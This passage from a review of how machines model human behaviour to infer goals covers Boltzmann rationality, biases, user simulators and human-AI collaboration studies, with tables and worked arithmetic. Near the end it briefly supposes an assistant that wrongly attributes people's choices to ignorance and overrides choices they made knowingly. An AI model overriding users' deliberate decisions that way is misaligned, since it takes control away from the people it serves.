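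The harm in this case comes more from the high beta than from the model's simple form. When beta is zero, every action is equally likely under every goal and the machine's estimate stays at the prior, so a Boltzmann model with a well-chosen beta never has to do worse than the prior on average. Chan and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against a model with few parameters only if the model draws strong conclusions from each action.

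Choosing beta well is hard. A machine that estimated beta from the myopic person's repeated choices would raise its estimate, because consistent choices make a person look reliable.

A designer who knows roughly what is wrong with a person's planning can improve on the Boltzmann assumption. In many of the tests, a machine that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better. A machine also did better when the person planned a fixed number of steps ahead and the model instead gave them a low discount factor, or the reverse. These results look more hopeful than Skalse and Abate's proof that no error in the discount factor is safe, but the tests excluded the shaped reward functions on which that proof depends. The machine could consider rewards in only three known states, with four possible values for each.

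Chan and colleagues do not report what happens when the machine assumes the wrong kind of bias, such as optimism in someone who is myopic, though this is the mistake designers have most reason to worry about with a realistic model.

### Biases that reveal a goal

A machine can infer the reward better from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one if it has the right model of the bias. In the random environments, this happened at one or more strengths of every bias except loss aversion. Strong optimism (ω = 3.16) helped most.

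In the driving task, a driver wants to merge into a lane that contains two slower cars while keeping up speed, and the machine must infer which of four weights the driver puts on speed. The driver plans 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, takes the first step and plans again. The machine is given this planning horizon. Chan and colleagues used one inference method that gives a probability to each weight and another that returns a single estimate of the reward function.

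| Planning horizon | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true weight | Similarity of the single estimate to the truth (1 is best) | Reward earned by following the estimate (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.44 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.25 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Ignoring the driver would give a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386, so the machine learned almost nothing from the driver who planned furthest ahead. That driver merged between the two cars whatever the weight on speed. The short-sighted drivers did the same when the weight was low, but left the road to overtake when it was high.

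The log losses fit a count of the weights the machine can't rule out. If two of the four weights lead to overtaking, two remain either way, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If only one does, the machine identifies that weight when it is the true one and otherwise has three left, for an average loss of 3/4 × ln 3, or 0.824. The whole benefit of myopia in this task seems to come from one dangerous manoeuvre.

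Noisy behaviour can also reveal a goal. Suppose one option is worth θ, a positive whole number, and the other is worth nothing. A rational person always picks the first, so their choices don't reveal θ. A Boltzmann-rational person picks it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−beta × θ)), which is different for every θ. Chan and colleagues use this case to prove that noisy behaviour can reveal everything about a reward function when rational behaviour reveals nothing.

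But the proof assumes that the machine has the exact probabilities, and learning them can take a long time. With beta = 1, a person with θ = 5 picks the first option 99.3 per cent of the time, and a person with θ = 6 picks it 99.8 per cent of the time. A machine would typically need to observe about 1,200 choices before the evidence favoured the right value by 20 to 1.

These results compare different people, each modeled correctly. A designer can choose the model but not the people. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act myopically when demonstrating a task, but they mainly argue that modeling a bias accurately helps more than removing an error, because the bias carries information.

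### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

A machine might learn from data how people plan, rather than assume a bias that does much harm if it is wrong. Shah and colleagues tested this with a neural network whose layers carry out ten rounds of approximate planning. Training can adjust those layers to plan as a biased person does. The simulated people moved around 14 × 14 grids with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Six of the simulated people acted without noise: one optimal, one myopic, one overconfident, one underconfident, and two hyperbolic discounters, one who foresaw temptation and one who did not. Another six planned in the same ways but chose actions with Boltzmann noise.

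Each method had 8,000 demonstrations. The first learning method was given the rewards behind 7,000 of them, used those to learn how the person planned, and then inferred the rewards behind the other 1,000. The second was given no rewards. It started from a network trained to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. Shah and colleagues compared both with networks that assumed a fixed kind of person, and with an exact planner with no learned approximation. Each score is the reward a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. The averages for the two groups of six come from the individual results in the paper's appendix.

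| Human model | Six noise-free people | Six noisy people | All twelve | Worst single result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 | 7.0 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 | 70.7 |
| Network, learned with some rewards known | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 79.2 |
| Network, learned with no rewards known | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 | 75.8 |
| Exact planner | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 | 8.7 |

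Learning beat both fixed assumptions on average and in the worst case. The Boltzmann assumption was the safer of the two fixed ones, as Skalse and Abate's theorems would suggest.

Systematic bias did surprisingly little harm in these grids. For the noise-free people, the network that assumed optimality did as well as the one that had learned their biases. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased person who eventually reaches the best square still shows the machine where it is, and that the machine can then score highly by going there and staying. The methods could differ much more on a task where this isn't enough to score well.

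The paper's abstract says that the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network dwarfs the benefit of learning. That conclusion rests on the optimal demonstrator, from whom the exact planner recovers 98.1 per cent of the maximum reward, against 86.9 per cent for the network that learned with some rewards known. (The paper gives 86.2 per cent for the method with no known rewards, but that figure belongs to a variant that adjusts the planner and the rewards in turn. The version the paper describes scored 88.5.)

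Over all twelve people, however, the exact planner averages only 71.9 per cent, worse than both learned networks and even the network that assumes Boltzmann rationality. It fails on noisy people, recovering only 8.7 per cent from the noisy person who is otherwise rational.

A wrong noise level alone should not cause that failure, because it only rescales the inferred rewards. Villin and colleagues also note this for the maximal causal entropy model. The exact planner used that kind of model, but the noisy people followed the Boltzmann model, and this mismatch may partly explain the failure.

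An exact planner with the right model of each person might have scored near 98 per cent every time, so the paper's headline claim may be right about the potential gains from better software. But it is not sound advice for a designer who lacks the right model, because the approximate network that learned about people was much safer than the exact planner that assumed too much about them.

Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted people's behavior in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. For the optimal demonstrator, ranking three of their eight methods by prediction gives the reverse of their order by reward recovered.

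| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Reward recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learned, with no starting point | 72.4% | 2.6% |

Several actions are often equally good, so low accuracy partly reflects guessing between ties. But the best predictor, in the last row, recovered almost nothing, and its score was 2.6 per cent for all twelve people, which suggests that the network learned to predict movements without using the inferred rewards. That would be one of the absurd explanations in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, a planner that ignores its goal. Steinhardt's advice to test a model in new situations would not have exposed this, because the network also predicted well in new grids with moved walls.

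### Tests in which the true model always competes

In the random environments, the machine had the true prior, so the correct human model was certain to perform best, and the experiment could only measure by how much. A real designer does not have the correct model and needs to know whether a fairly realistic but wrong model performs better than a crude one.

Hong and colleagues come closer to answering that question but do not answer it. In their gridworlds, a person can stop at a safe waypoint worth 1 or cross dangerous ground to a goal worth 3, and the machine has to infer what the goal is worth. Moves go astray 30 per cent of the time. A person who underestimates this risk heads for the goal too readily, and a myopic person settles for the waypoint too readily, so a machine that assumes noisy rationality will misjudge the goal's worth. In a second task, the person lands a spacecraft in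 the game Lunar Lander and the machine infers the position of the landing pad. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines would push the craft, and others were still learning to fly.

In all these tests, the machine's model stayed fixed while the person's behavior diverged from it. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the person's bias, and less than proportionally to the divergence between person and model. This is reassuring for a designer who uses a noisy-rational or near-optimal model for people who are nearly rational. But the machine had to infer only one number in each task, which left little room for the ambiguity that makes small errors dangerous.

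For their last test, Hong and colleagues recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The imitation then served as the true person, and the machine's model was a mixture:

assumed behaviour = α × imitation of the players + (1 − α) × near-optimal play.

As α rose from 0 to 1, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that better human models will lead to better inference in practice.

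As α increases, however, the mixture moves in a straight line towards the players' true behaviour. If players fire an engine 90 per cent of the time in some situation and a near-optimal pilot does so 10 per cent of the time, the model's forecast rises through 30, 50 and 70 per cent. Every error shrinks at the same rate and none changes direction. Psychologists instead improve a model by adding a particular bias, perhaps with the wrong strength, and leaving its other errors as they were. In the earlier example of the train and the bus, a model with a smaller divergence inferred a worse reward because its remaining error no longer had an opposite error to offset it. This could not happen with Hong and colleagues' mixtures, because each one is a blend of near-optimal play and the players' true behaviour.

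More recent simulations mostly give the richer model the same advantage. *More Than Irrational* (2025) infers the memory limits of simulated agents that forget what they have seen, and acknowledges that the simulated user and the inference method both use an accurate model of the environment. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), simulated annotators compare answers whose true rewards are known. Each answer's appeal varies around its true reward, more for some answers than for others, and five annotators vote on each pair. A model that estimates this spread as well as the reward did better overall than the Bradley-Terry model. But the researchers generated the votes from the kind of distribution that the winning model assumes, and gave that model extra labels on individual answers.

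*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* reverses the usual arrangement by giving the wrong model the extra parameters. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to reproduce the inattentive driver's behaviour even though it could add a separate reward for driving on the ice that the driver tended to overlook. Extra parameters make a model of a person more realistic only if they describe the mistake the person actually makes.

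### A false horizon that helps

The clearest simulated case for a cruder model comes from Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated experts were perfectly rational and had a discount factor of 0.99. The machine could assume that value or a lower one. In all four tasks, on grids with 4 to 6 goals or with rewards that depended on nearby objects, assuming a lower value gave a policy closer to the expert's than assuming the true one. This held for both of the standard inference methods they tried and for every amount of data. With few demonstrations, the number of mistakes typically fell as the assumed discount factor rose, then started to climb steeply before the assumed factor reached the true value.

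The explanation is the trade-off between bias and variance. A machine that assumes short-sighted people considers fewer policies as possible explanations, so it has less opportunity to fit accidents in a small sample. Xu and colleagues prove that the number of policies that can be optimal never falls as the discount factor rises. In their count there is only one such policy when the discount factor is zero. (That requires the action with the highest immediate reward in each state to be the same under every candidate reward function. If it could differ, every policy would be optimal for some candidate even at zero.)

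They also derive a limit on the loss from a shortened horizon, but it is too loose to explain the results. On a grid with 100 squares and a true discount factor of 0.99, guaranteeing a loss of less than half the maximum with 95 per cent confidence would take more than half a million demonstrated actions, even if the machine had only one policy to consider. The evidence for the effect comes from the experiment, which used a number of demonstrated actions closer to the number of squares.

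Chan and colleagues found that the correct model always did best, while Xu and colleagues found that a false one did better. The results differ because Chan and colleagues keep a probability for each of a small set of candidate reward functions, which protects against overfitting, while the methods Xu and colleagues tested choose a single reward function from a very large set. With those methods, the false horizon provides some of the protection against overfitting that a good prior would have provided.

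The benefit may also be limited to imitation. Xu and colleagues counted the squares where the learned policy differed from the expert's, and the machine used the same false discount factor to infer the rewards and to plan with them. In the walk to the office by way of the café, two such errors cancelled as long as nothing changed. An inferred reward function that closely reproduces the expert's choices on one grid may still lead to wrong choices on another grid, or when the discount factor is corrected. These experiments did not test either case.

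Designers can find a good horizon without knowing the true one. Xu and colleagues held back a fifth of the demonstrations, tried 20 discount factors on the rest, and kept the one that best predicted the part held back. This worked almost as well as choosing with knowledge of the expert's action on every square. But the method selects for prediction, so it suits a machine that will imitate the expert and is a poor guide to the rewards.

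### Simulated people built from real behaviour

Researchers can also train a simulated person on records of real people instead of inventing a bias. *AssistanceZero* does this for a version of the building game Minecraft, in which an assistant that can't see the plan helps someone build a house. The researchers recorded 18 sessions by five people and built eight human models. Two only pursued the goal, one with some randomness to approximate Boltzmann rationality. Three imitated the recorded players. The other three combined imitation with planning, so they worked towards the goal but preferred moves a real player might make. The table compares four of these models. Cross entropy measures how badly a model predicts real players' actions, so lower is better.

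| Human model | Cross entropy, players building alone | Share of the house built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Goal-seeking, with search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | | 80% |

The Boltzmann-style model predicts very poorly, with a cross entropy of 12.23. The game has more than 20,000 possible actions, and guessing at random among 20,000 would give a cross entropy of about 9.9 (in natural logarithms, as is usual). The higher score means that the model often gave nearly all its probability to actions the player did not take. It also built much faster than any real player, which again suggests too little noise as much as too simple a form.

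The researchers trained one assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with the two purely goal-seeking models did worst. Those trained with a combination of imitation and planning did best, although pure imitation predicted real players slightly better. When a model only imitates, small errors accumulate, so the simulated player falls behind and the assistant learns to help someone slower than any real player. Keeping the combined model closer to imitation improves its predictions, lowering the cross entropy to 1.91, but it then builds only 65 per cent of the house in ten minutes. The researchers chose the version that matched people's performance instead.

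This is better evidence for realistic models than a test with invented biases, because most assistants worked with simulated people they had not trained with. The comparison was still uneven, because six of the eight test partners came from the same 18 recordings. An assistant trained with one of those six was therefore tested mostly with similar partners, while an assistant trained with a purely goal-seeking model was tested with only one other partner of that kind.

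Language models now play the simulated person in many experiments on chat assistants. The simplest method is to instruct a model to act as a user with a given aim. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) cites several studies in which such simulators were unrealistic and drifted from how real users behave. *SimulatorArena* (2025), which draws on 909 real conversations with nine language models, finds that simulators given a particular user's profile write more realistic messages than those given general instructions. A more advanced method is to train the simulator on users' messages from real conversations.

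*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) tests how this affects an assistant. Its researchers trained some assistants with role-playing language models and another with a simulator that had learned from real users, then also tested each assistant with the other kind of simulated user. With role-playing users, the assistants trained on role-play came within 1.0 point of the other assistant. With the learned simulator, the gap grew to 2.2 points. The researchers conclude that assistants trained on role-play had partly adapted to quirks of their simulated users instead of giving better answers. Earlier studies had missed this weakness because they tested each assistant only with the kind of simulated user it was trained on.

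## Experiments with human demonstrators and users

Real people can depart from a human model in ways that nobody thought to simulate. Testing a model on people requires knowing their goals, so researchers usually assign the goals, by paying volunteers for points or showing them a house to copy. The results seem to conflict. On a small grid, interpreting demonstrations literally worked at least as well as interpreting them pragmatically, but assistants that work alongside people have mostly done better with more realistic human models.

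### Teachers and non-teachers on a grid

Milli and Dragan tested their ranking of literal and pragmatic robots on demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected in 2016. Sixty online volunteers crossed small grids to reach a goal worth 10 points. The grids contained orange, purple and cyan tiles. Stepping on a given colour either was safe or deducted 2 points, so there were 8 possible reward functions. Volunteers earned two cents per point.

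Ho and colleagues asked half of the volunteers only to earn points. They told the other half that someone would watch them and then cross a different grid, and that they would also earn that person's points. The second group more often walked over several safe colours and looped back over safe tiles, which earned no points directly but showed the watcher that those colours were harmless.

Milli and Dragan's literal robot assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational. Their pragmatic robot assumes that people also give themselves a bonus at each step:

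bonus = κ × (literal robot's belief in the true reward function after the step − its belief before the step).

The number κ measures how much the person cares about teaching. If κ were 20, a step that ruled out half of the eight reward functions would raise the belief in the true one from 1/8 to 1/4 and earn a bonus of 2.5 points, more than the penalty for a dangerous tile. Both robots start with equal belief in all eight reward functions, update after every step and guess the most probable one at the end. Milli and Dragan score each robot by how often its guess is right.

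| People | Robot | Rank in the theorem | Rank with real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | Pragmatic | 1 | 2 |
| Teachers | Literal | 2 | 1 |
| Non-teachers | Literal | 3 | 3 |
| Non-teachers | Pragmatic | 4 | 4 |

The pragmatic robot did significantly worse with non-teachers than the literal robot did with teachers. With teachers, the difference between the two robots was not significant, so the data do not establish that a literal reading of teachers is better, but the pragmatic robot lacked the advantage it should have had with the people it was designed for. It had that advantage when Milli and Dragan replaced the volunteers with simulated people who followed the models exactly, so the problem came from a difference between real teachers and the model of them.

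### The search for a cause

Perhaps some of the people who had agreed to teach did not do so. The pedagogic model fitted 70.0 per cent of the teachers better than the literal model did, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of the non-teachers. (With about 30 teachers, sampling error alone would allow a true share of anywhere from 52 to 83 per cent.)

Milli and Dragan then simulated a population in which 70 per cent of people taught and the rest only pursued the goal. The pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten points to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This implies that the pragmatic robot guessed right for nearly all of the teachers and about two-thirds of the non-teachers. It was still more accurate than the literal robot, so a minority of non-teachers cannot explain why it was less accurate than the literal robot with real people.

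They also tried a model in which a person chooses each action from the pedagogic model with probability α and from the literal model otherwise. An α of 0.5 fitted the teachers best as a group, and the pragmatic robot was right about simulated people with that α 97 per cent of the time. When each simulated person had the α of a real teacher, the robot's accuracy fell back to 90 per cent.

Surprisingly, mixing only 1 per cent of either model into the other gave a far better fit to the teachers than the other model alone. This is probably because the teachers took some actions that each pure model makes almost impossible, and one such action can ruin the fit of a whole demonstration. If a model gives an action a probability of one in a million, the log-probability is −13.8. Mixing in 1 per cent of a model that gives the same action a probability of one half raises this to −5.3. An action that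 is almost impossible under the true reward function can also badly mislead a robot, because it makes any reward function that allows the action look much more probable.

The mixture predicted the teachers' steps better, so Milli and Dragan gave it to the pragmatic robot as its human model. The robot's estimates of the goal did not improve, which is consistent with their proof about prediction and inference. They conclude that real teachers also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified, and that the literal robot is less sensitive to these departures.

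This is the most direct evidence from real people for the literal reading, but it comes from one small task and one dataset. Milli and Dragan took the settings of both models from later work by Ho and colleagues, who had chosen them to best match the demonstrations qualitatively. The pragmatic robot might have done better with a different κ. The volunteers also thought they were teaching another person, whereas the pedagogic model describes someone teaching a literal robot. People may leave more implicit when they expect an intelligent watcher.

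The scoring counts only the robot's best guess, not its confidence. In the earlier lawn example, both robots would guess "forbidden" after seeing someone use the pavement and would score the same, although one is certain and the other gives that answer a probability of 2/3. The experiment therefore does not measure overconfidence, which is the main danger of a pragmatic reading. Lazarski and Fisac found that the literal robot did worst when a person had only one move to make the goal clear. The experiment does not test this situation either, because Ho and colleagues' teachers could walk over as many safe tiles as they liked.

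### Helping people build a house

The results seem to differ when a machine acts alongside the person. In the Minecraft game of *AssistanceZero*, the player sees the planned house as a transparent outline, while the assistant has to infer the plan from the player's actions. Both gain 1 point for a correct change to a block and lose 1 point for a wrong one. The assistant's neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the player will do next. The assistant then searches through possible sequences of moves before choosing one.

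The assistant learns all this by practising with simulated players, so if they are unrealistic, it learns a false link between what people do and what they want to build. In the cross-tests described earlier, assistants did best when they had trained with players that combined imitation and search, a method called piKL. The search mostly considers moves that are likely under the imitation model, and favours those that bring the house closer to the plan. When the researchers put less weight on imitation than they finally chose, the simulated player finished 82 per cent of the house in ten minutes, close to the real players' 80 per cent, but it predicted their moves less well.

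In three minutes, real players finished 25 per cent of the house and the chosen piKL model finished 26 per cent, while the two models that only maximise reward finished about 80 per cent. An assistant that practises with such a fast and accurate builder has little left to do. It probably also learns to treat every block as reliable evidence of the plan, which is a mistake when people misplace blocks. Pure imitation builds too slowly. The piKL model avoids both problems. Its only psychological assumption is that people pursue their goal, and the rest of the model comes from 18 recorded sessions.

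Those recordings also give evidence of how much people change their behaviour when they have a helper. In nine sessions the player worked alone, and in the other nine an experienced human assistant helped. The researchers trained one imitation model on each half. When predicting players who had a helper, the model trained on helped players had a cross entropy of 2.06 and the one trained on solo players had 2.15 (lower is better). When predicting solo players, the two models had 2.13 and 2.11 respectively. So having a helper changed people's moves only slightly, at least as far as the network could detect from five players. An imitation model can learn such changes without its designer having to decide whether people are literal or pedagogic.

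Sixteen people then played with the finished assistant. Each built the same house five times: once for practice, then once alone, once with the finished assistant, once with an assistant that imitated a human helper, and once with an expert human. The researchers varied the order of the last four rounds and did not tell players which assistant they had.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness rating out of 5 (90% confidence interval) |
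|---|---|
| Imitation of a human helper | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| *AssistanceZero*, trained with piKL | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Expert human | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

Players placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the new assistant than they did alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often broke the others of the same kind.

This shows that an assistant trained with a realistic human model can help real people, but it does not show that the realistic model was the reason. The researchers did not give volunteers an assistant trained with a reward-maximising model, so the comparison between human models comes from simulations. Volunteers did try an imitation-based assistant, but it was trained by an entirely different method. It had also been of little use to simulated players, building about 3 per cent of the house, compared with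 26 per cent for the new assistant.

### Cooking with strangers

Researchers have compared more ways of modelling people in a version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen and earn the same points for each soup they deliver. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why a false model of a partner does more harm here than in chess. A machine that plans for perfect play can only gain from an opponent's mistakes, and in one of their examples it scores 7 points instead of the expected 3. With a partner, it may rely on a move that never comes, and in the matching example it scores 1 point instead of the expected 8.

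Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, trained a network to imitate the players, and then trained an artificial cook to work with the imitation. Two other cooks learned only by playing with copies of themselves or with other artificial cooks, and both developed rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, one of them used only the top pot and waited there for its soup while its human partner filled the other.

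Sixty people each played with one of the three cooks. The cook trained with the imitation model scored significantly higher overall than either of the others, though it did less well in two kitchens where the imitation model didn't closely match how people play. The gap was smaller than in simulations, probably because real players learn to work around a rigid partner.

In a further test, Carroll and colleagues gave the imitation model to a planning program, which searched for the best response to it. They then paired the program with a second imitation model, trained on other recordings from the same pool of players, and the program got stuck in loops. It did well only when it had the exact model of its partner. A human model close to the data was therefore not safe in itself, because a planner that relied on every detail could fail when the partner differed slightly from the model.

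The imitation model behaves more randomly than a trained cook, so Carroll and colleagues considered whether their main result came from its partner seeing more situations, rather than from the model's resemblance to people. They thought this unlikely. But in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) found that training with varied partners could work better than training with one imitation model. They trained 32 cooks separately, each with a copy of itself, and saved each one at the start, middle and end of training. A new cook then learned to work with all 96 versions, which included beginners, average cooks and experts with different habits.

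With 114 human players, this cook delivered more soup than one trained with an imitation model, and players preferred it. When Strouse and colleagues left the unskilled earlier versions of its partners out of training, deliveries fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game with a simulated human, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a partner that acted at random. A cook trained only with experts has not learned how to respond when its partner stands still, as people often do.

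Together, the 96 versions cover many ways a person might behave, though none is a realistic model of a person. However, the comparison put imitation at a disadvantage. Strouse and colleagues trained their imitation model on about a third as much play per kitchen as Carroll and colleagues had used, and a cook that practises with only one model has little protection against that model's errors.

In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared both approaches again with 80 players and got a different result. They added a harder kitchen, where cooks could make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient could ruin the dish. In that kitchen, a cook trained with a single imitation model did better than cooks trained with any of three varied populations. Liang and colleagues got better results still by combining the approaches. They trained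 a network to generate new partners from the play of a varied population, then used a few dozen recorded games to steer it towards partners that resembled people. The resulting cook beat the best of the older methods by 60 per cent in a standard kitchen and 43 per cent in the harder one.

In the newest of these studies, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an AI cook in varied kitchens as well as with varied partners. It scored higher with human players in two unfamiliar kitchens than rivals that had trained there. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports good results with 40 players after training with varied and deliberately imperfect partners.

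| Study | Human players | Partners that the best cook trained with | Did it use human data? | Did it beat a cook trained with one imitation model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 | One imitation model | Yes | It was that cook |
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | Varied cooks | No | Yes |
| Liang and colleagues | 80 | Generated cooks, steered towards real play | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | Varied cooks in varied kitchens | No | Not compared with people |

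The last row doesn't settle whether variety can replace human data entirely, because none of the rival methods that Zhang and colleagues tested with people had used human data. But the table is evidence against training with a single model of the partner, even a realistic one.

These cooks always know that the goal is to deliver soup, so they have to predict what their partner will do but never have to infer what their partner wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes how such a cook can fail when its partner has a different goal. In one kitchen, tomato soup takes many extra moves, so a population trained to score points makes only onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may still want to make tomato soup, and a cook trained with that population disrupts the plan because its training partners differed in habits and skill but all had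 the same goal. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known and fixed reward function, and that it may produce poor partners if people have other aims.

### A theory of risk against noisy rationality

Another way to improve on noisy rationality is to add a psychological theory. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, used cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort both rewards and probabilities when they face risk. Someone who may gain R points with probability p acts as if the gain were worth R^a and had the weight

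w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g),

where a and g lie between 0 and 1. Losses have their own exponents and an extra weight for how much worse they feel than gains. The person then makes a noisy choice based on the distorted values. The theory adds five parameters to the noise level of the Boltzmann model.

In the main experiment, a person and a robot arm stack cups. A stable tower always earns 20 points. An unstable one earns 105 points if it stands, but it collapses four times in five, so it is worth 21 points on average. Most of the 50 people in an online survey chose the stable tower. The Boltzmann model cannot predict this, because it never gives the option with the higher average score a probability below one half, whatever the noise level. At best, it predicts that people are equally likely to choose either tower.

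Whether prospect theory predicts that people choose the stable tower depends on its parameters. If a is 0.88 and g is 0.61, the unstable tower has a distorted value of 15.7 and the stable one 14.0, so the model still predicts the unstable tower. Lowering a to 0.5 changes the values to 2.7 and 4.5, so the model predicts the stable tower instead. Researchers therefore have to estimate from data how cautious people are.

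Ten people then built towers with the real robot. They chose the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials, and the robot that assumed noisy rationality often reached for the cup they wanted. They finished sooner with the risk-aware robot. Its arm also travelled a shorter distance, which Kwon and colleagues treat as a sign of safety because interference forced the robot to replan and take a longer path.

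The evidence from the surveys is weaker than it looks. Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to people's choices and then tested them on the same choices. The Boltzmann model is a special case of their risk-aware model, with the distortions switched off, so the risk-aware model could hardly have fitted worse. Their significance tests for prediction also compare 30 draws of the fitted parameters rather than individual people, so they do not show how the result would vary with other volunteers. The laboratory study is more convincing because it measured what happened when the robot acted on its predictions, but it included only ten people.

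The richer, risk-aware model helped only in some circumstances. In a survey about driving, 30 people chose whether to stop at a yellow light. Most stopped even when they had only a 5 per cent chance of meeting a red light, although driving on was better on average, and the risk-aware model fitted those choices much better than noisy rationality did. When the chance was 95 per cent, stopping was the best choice and the two models did equally well. When one option was far better than the other, people took it 93 per cent of the time. Noisy rationality therefore failed mainly where the options were close in value, as with towers worth 20 and 21 points. Such a choice hardly matters to the person, but a robot that predicts it wrongly can still collide with them.

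Kwon and colleagues gave the robot the rewards, so they tested prediction, not inference. Their data suggest that a robot that assumed noisy rationality and had to infer from people's choices how much they valued the unstable tower would mistake their caution for a lower valuation. It would conclude that the tower was worth less than 100 points to them, the value at which the two towers are equal on average.

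A richer model can also lead an assistant to infer mistakes that people have not made. *Fix the Mind, Not the Move* (2026) reports a study of an assistant that models users' false beliefs and corrects them in words. The researchers withheld some instructions, such as how to open a locked door, from 20 users in a modified Overcooked kitchen, so that each group started with two misconceptions. In an average session, users received 1.90 tips with new information and 1.64 with information they already had, so nearly half of the tips addressed gaps in knowledge that did not exist. An unnecessary tip does little harm, but an assistant that wrongly attributed people's choices to ignorance could override choices they had made knowingly.

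### More theory or more data

Chat assistants allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can keep the human model's size fixed and change only what it has learned from. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* used the same language model as the starting point for both kinds of simulated user, one that role-played and one that had learned from real conversations. It followed its cross-tests on simulated users with a study of 283 real people.

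People preferred the assistant trained with role-play to the original in 51 per cent of comparisons, which is no detectable improvement. They preferred the assistant trained with the learned user to the original in 58 per cent, and to the role-play assistant in 57 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to role-playing users being too predictable and cooperative, whereas real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated.

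Adding detail to the role-play helped less than adding data. The researchers measured how often each trained assistant beat the original one on a benchmark of real users' tasks.

| Simulated user | Wins against the original assistant |
|---|---|
| Role-play throughout | 55.4% |
| Role-play after a real opening message | 59.9% |
| Role-play with an assigned personality, such as impatience | 61.3% |
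| Trained on real users' messages | 68.4% |
| Larger model, trained on real users' messages | 75.0% |

Using a larger role-playing model did not clearly improve the results. The learned user's advantage was greatest in open-ended work such as creative writing. The researchers found no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where an answer is usually right or wrong regardless of the user.

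In the collaboration studies, the most successful human models contained little psychological theory. They imitated people, covered a wide range of possible partners, or did both. Kwon and colleagues' model is the exception, but its parameters still had to be set using people's choices. Milli and Dragan's pragmatic robot used an elaborate account of why people act, but its settings were chosen for a qualitative match, and it gained nothing from the extra depth. These results support realism, in the sense of closeness to recorded behaviour, much more than they support adding a named bias or another level of strategic reasoning.

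But staying close to the data helped these machines partly because the data included people's goals. The Minecraft researchers knew which house each player was trying to build, so their imitation model could learn how people act when they want a particular house. With only a record of the moves, the model would have faced the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, in which any goal can fit the behaviour.

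Ordinary users have no plan assigned by a researcher, so in the chat experiment a language model read each recorded conversation and summarised what the user had wanted. The simulated user then pursued that goal, and during training the model that had written the summaries and one other language model judged the assistant's answers against it. If a summary was wrong, the simulated user would write like the real user but pursue a goal that person never had.

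## Models of the people who compare AI answers

Developers usually interpret comparisons of AI answers with the Bradley-Terry model, which leaves out much of what annotators do. Annotators get tired, disagree with each other and overlook things. Richer models are meant to account for this, and simple arithmetic shows their potential benefits and drawbacks.

Suppose the true gap between two answers is 3. An annotator guesses at random on 20 per cent of comparisons and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry model with beta = 1, which gives the better answer a 95.3 per cent chance. The annotator therefore picks the better answer with probability 0.8 × 0.953 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.862. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model alone to these choices gives a gap of ln(0.862 / 0.138), or about 1.8, which is too small but still puts the answers in the right order.

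A richer model adds a guessing rate g:

P(A over B) = (1 − g) × (Bradley-Terry probability) + g / 2.

With g set to 0.2, it recovers the true gap of 3. Now suppose the annotator is attentive and picks the better answer 95.3 per cent of the time. A model that assumes 20 per cent guessing allows a rate of at most 90 per cent, so its fit keeps improving as the gap grows, and the estimate goes to infinity.

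| Assumed guessing rate | Inferred gap if the annotator guesses 20% of the time | Inferred gap if the annotator is attentive |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (Bradley-Terry) | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 10% | 2.2 | infinite |
| 20% | 3.0 | infinite |
| 25% | 4.0 | infinite |

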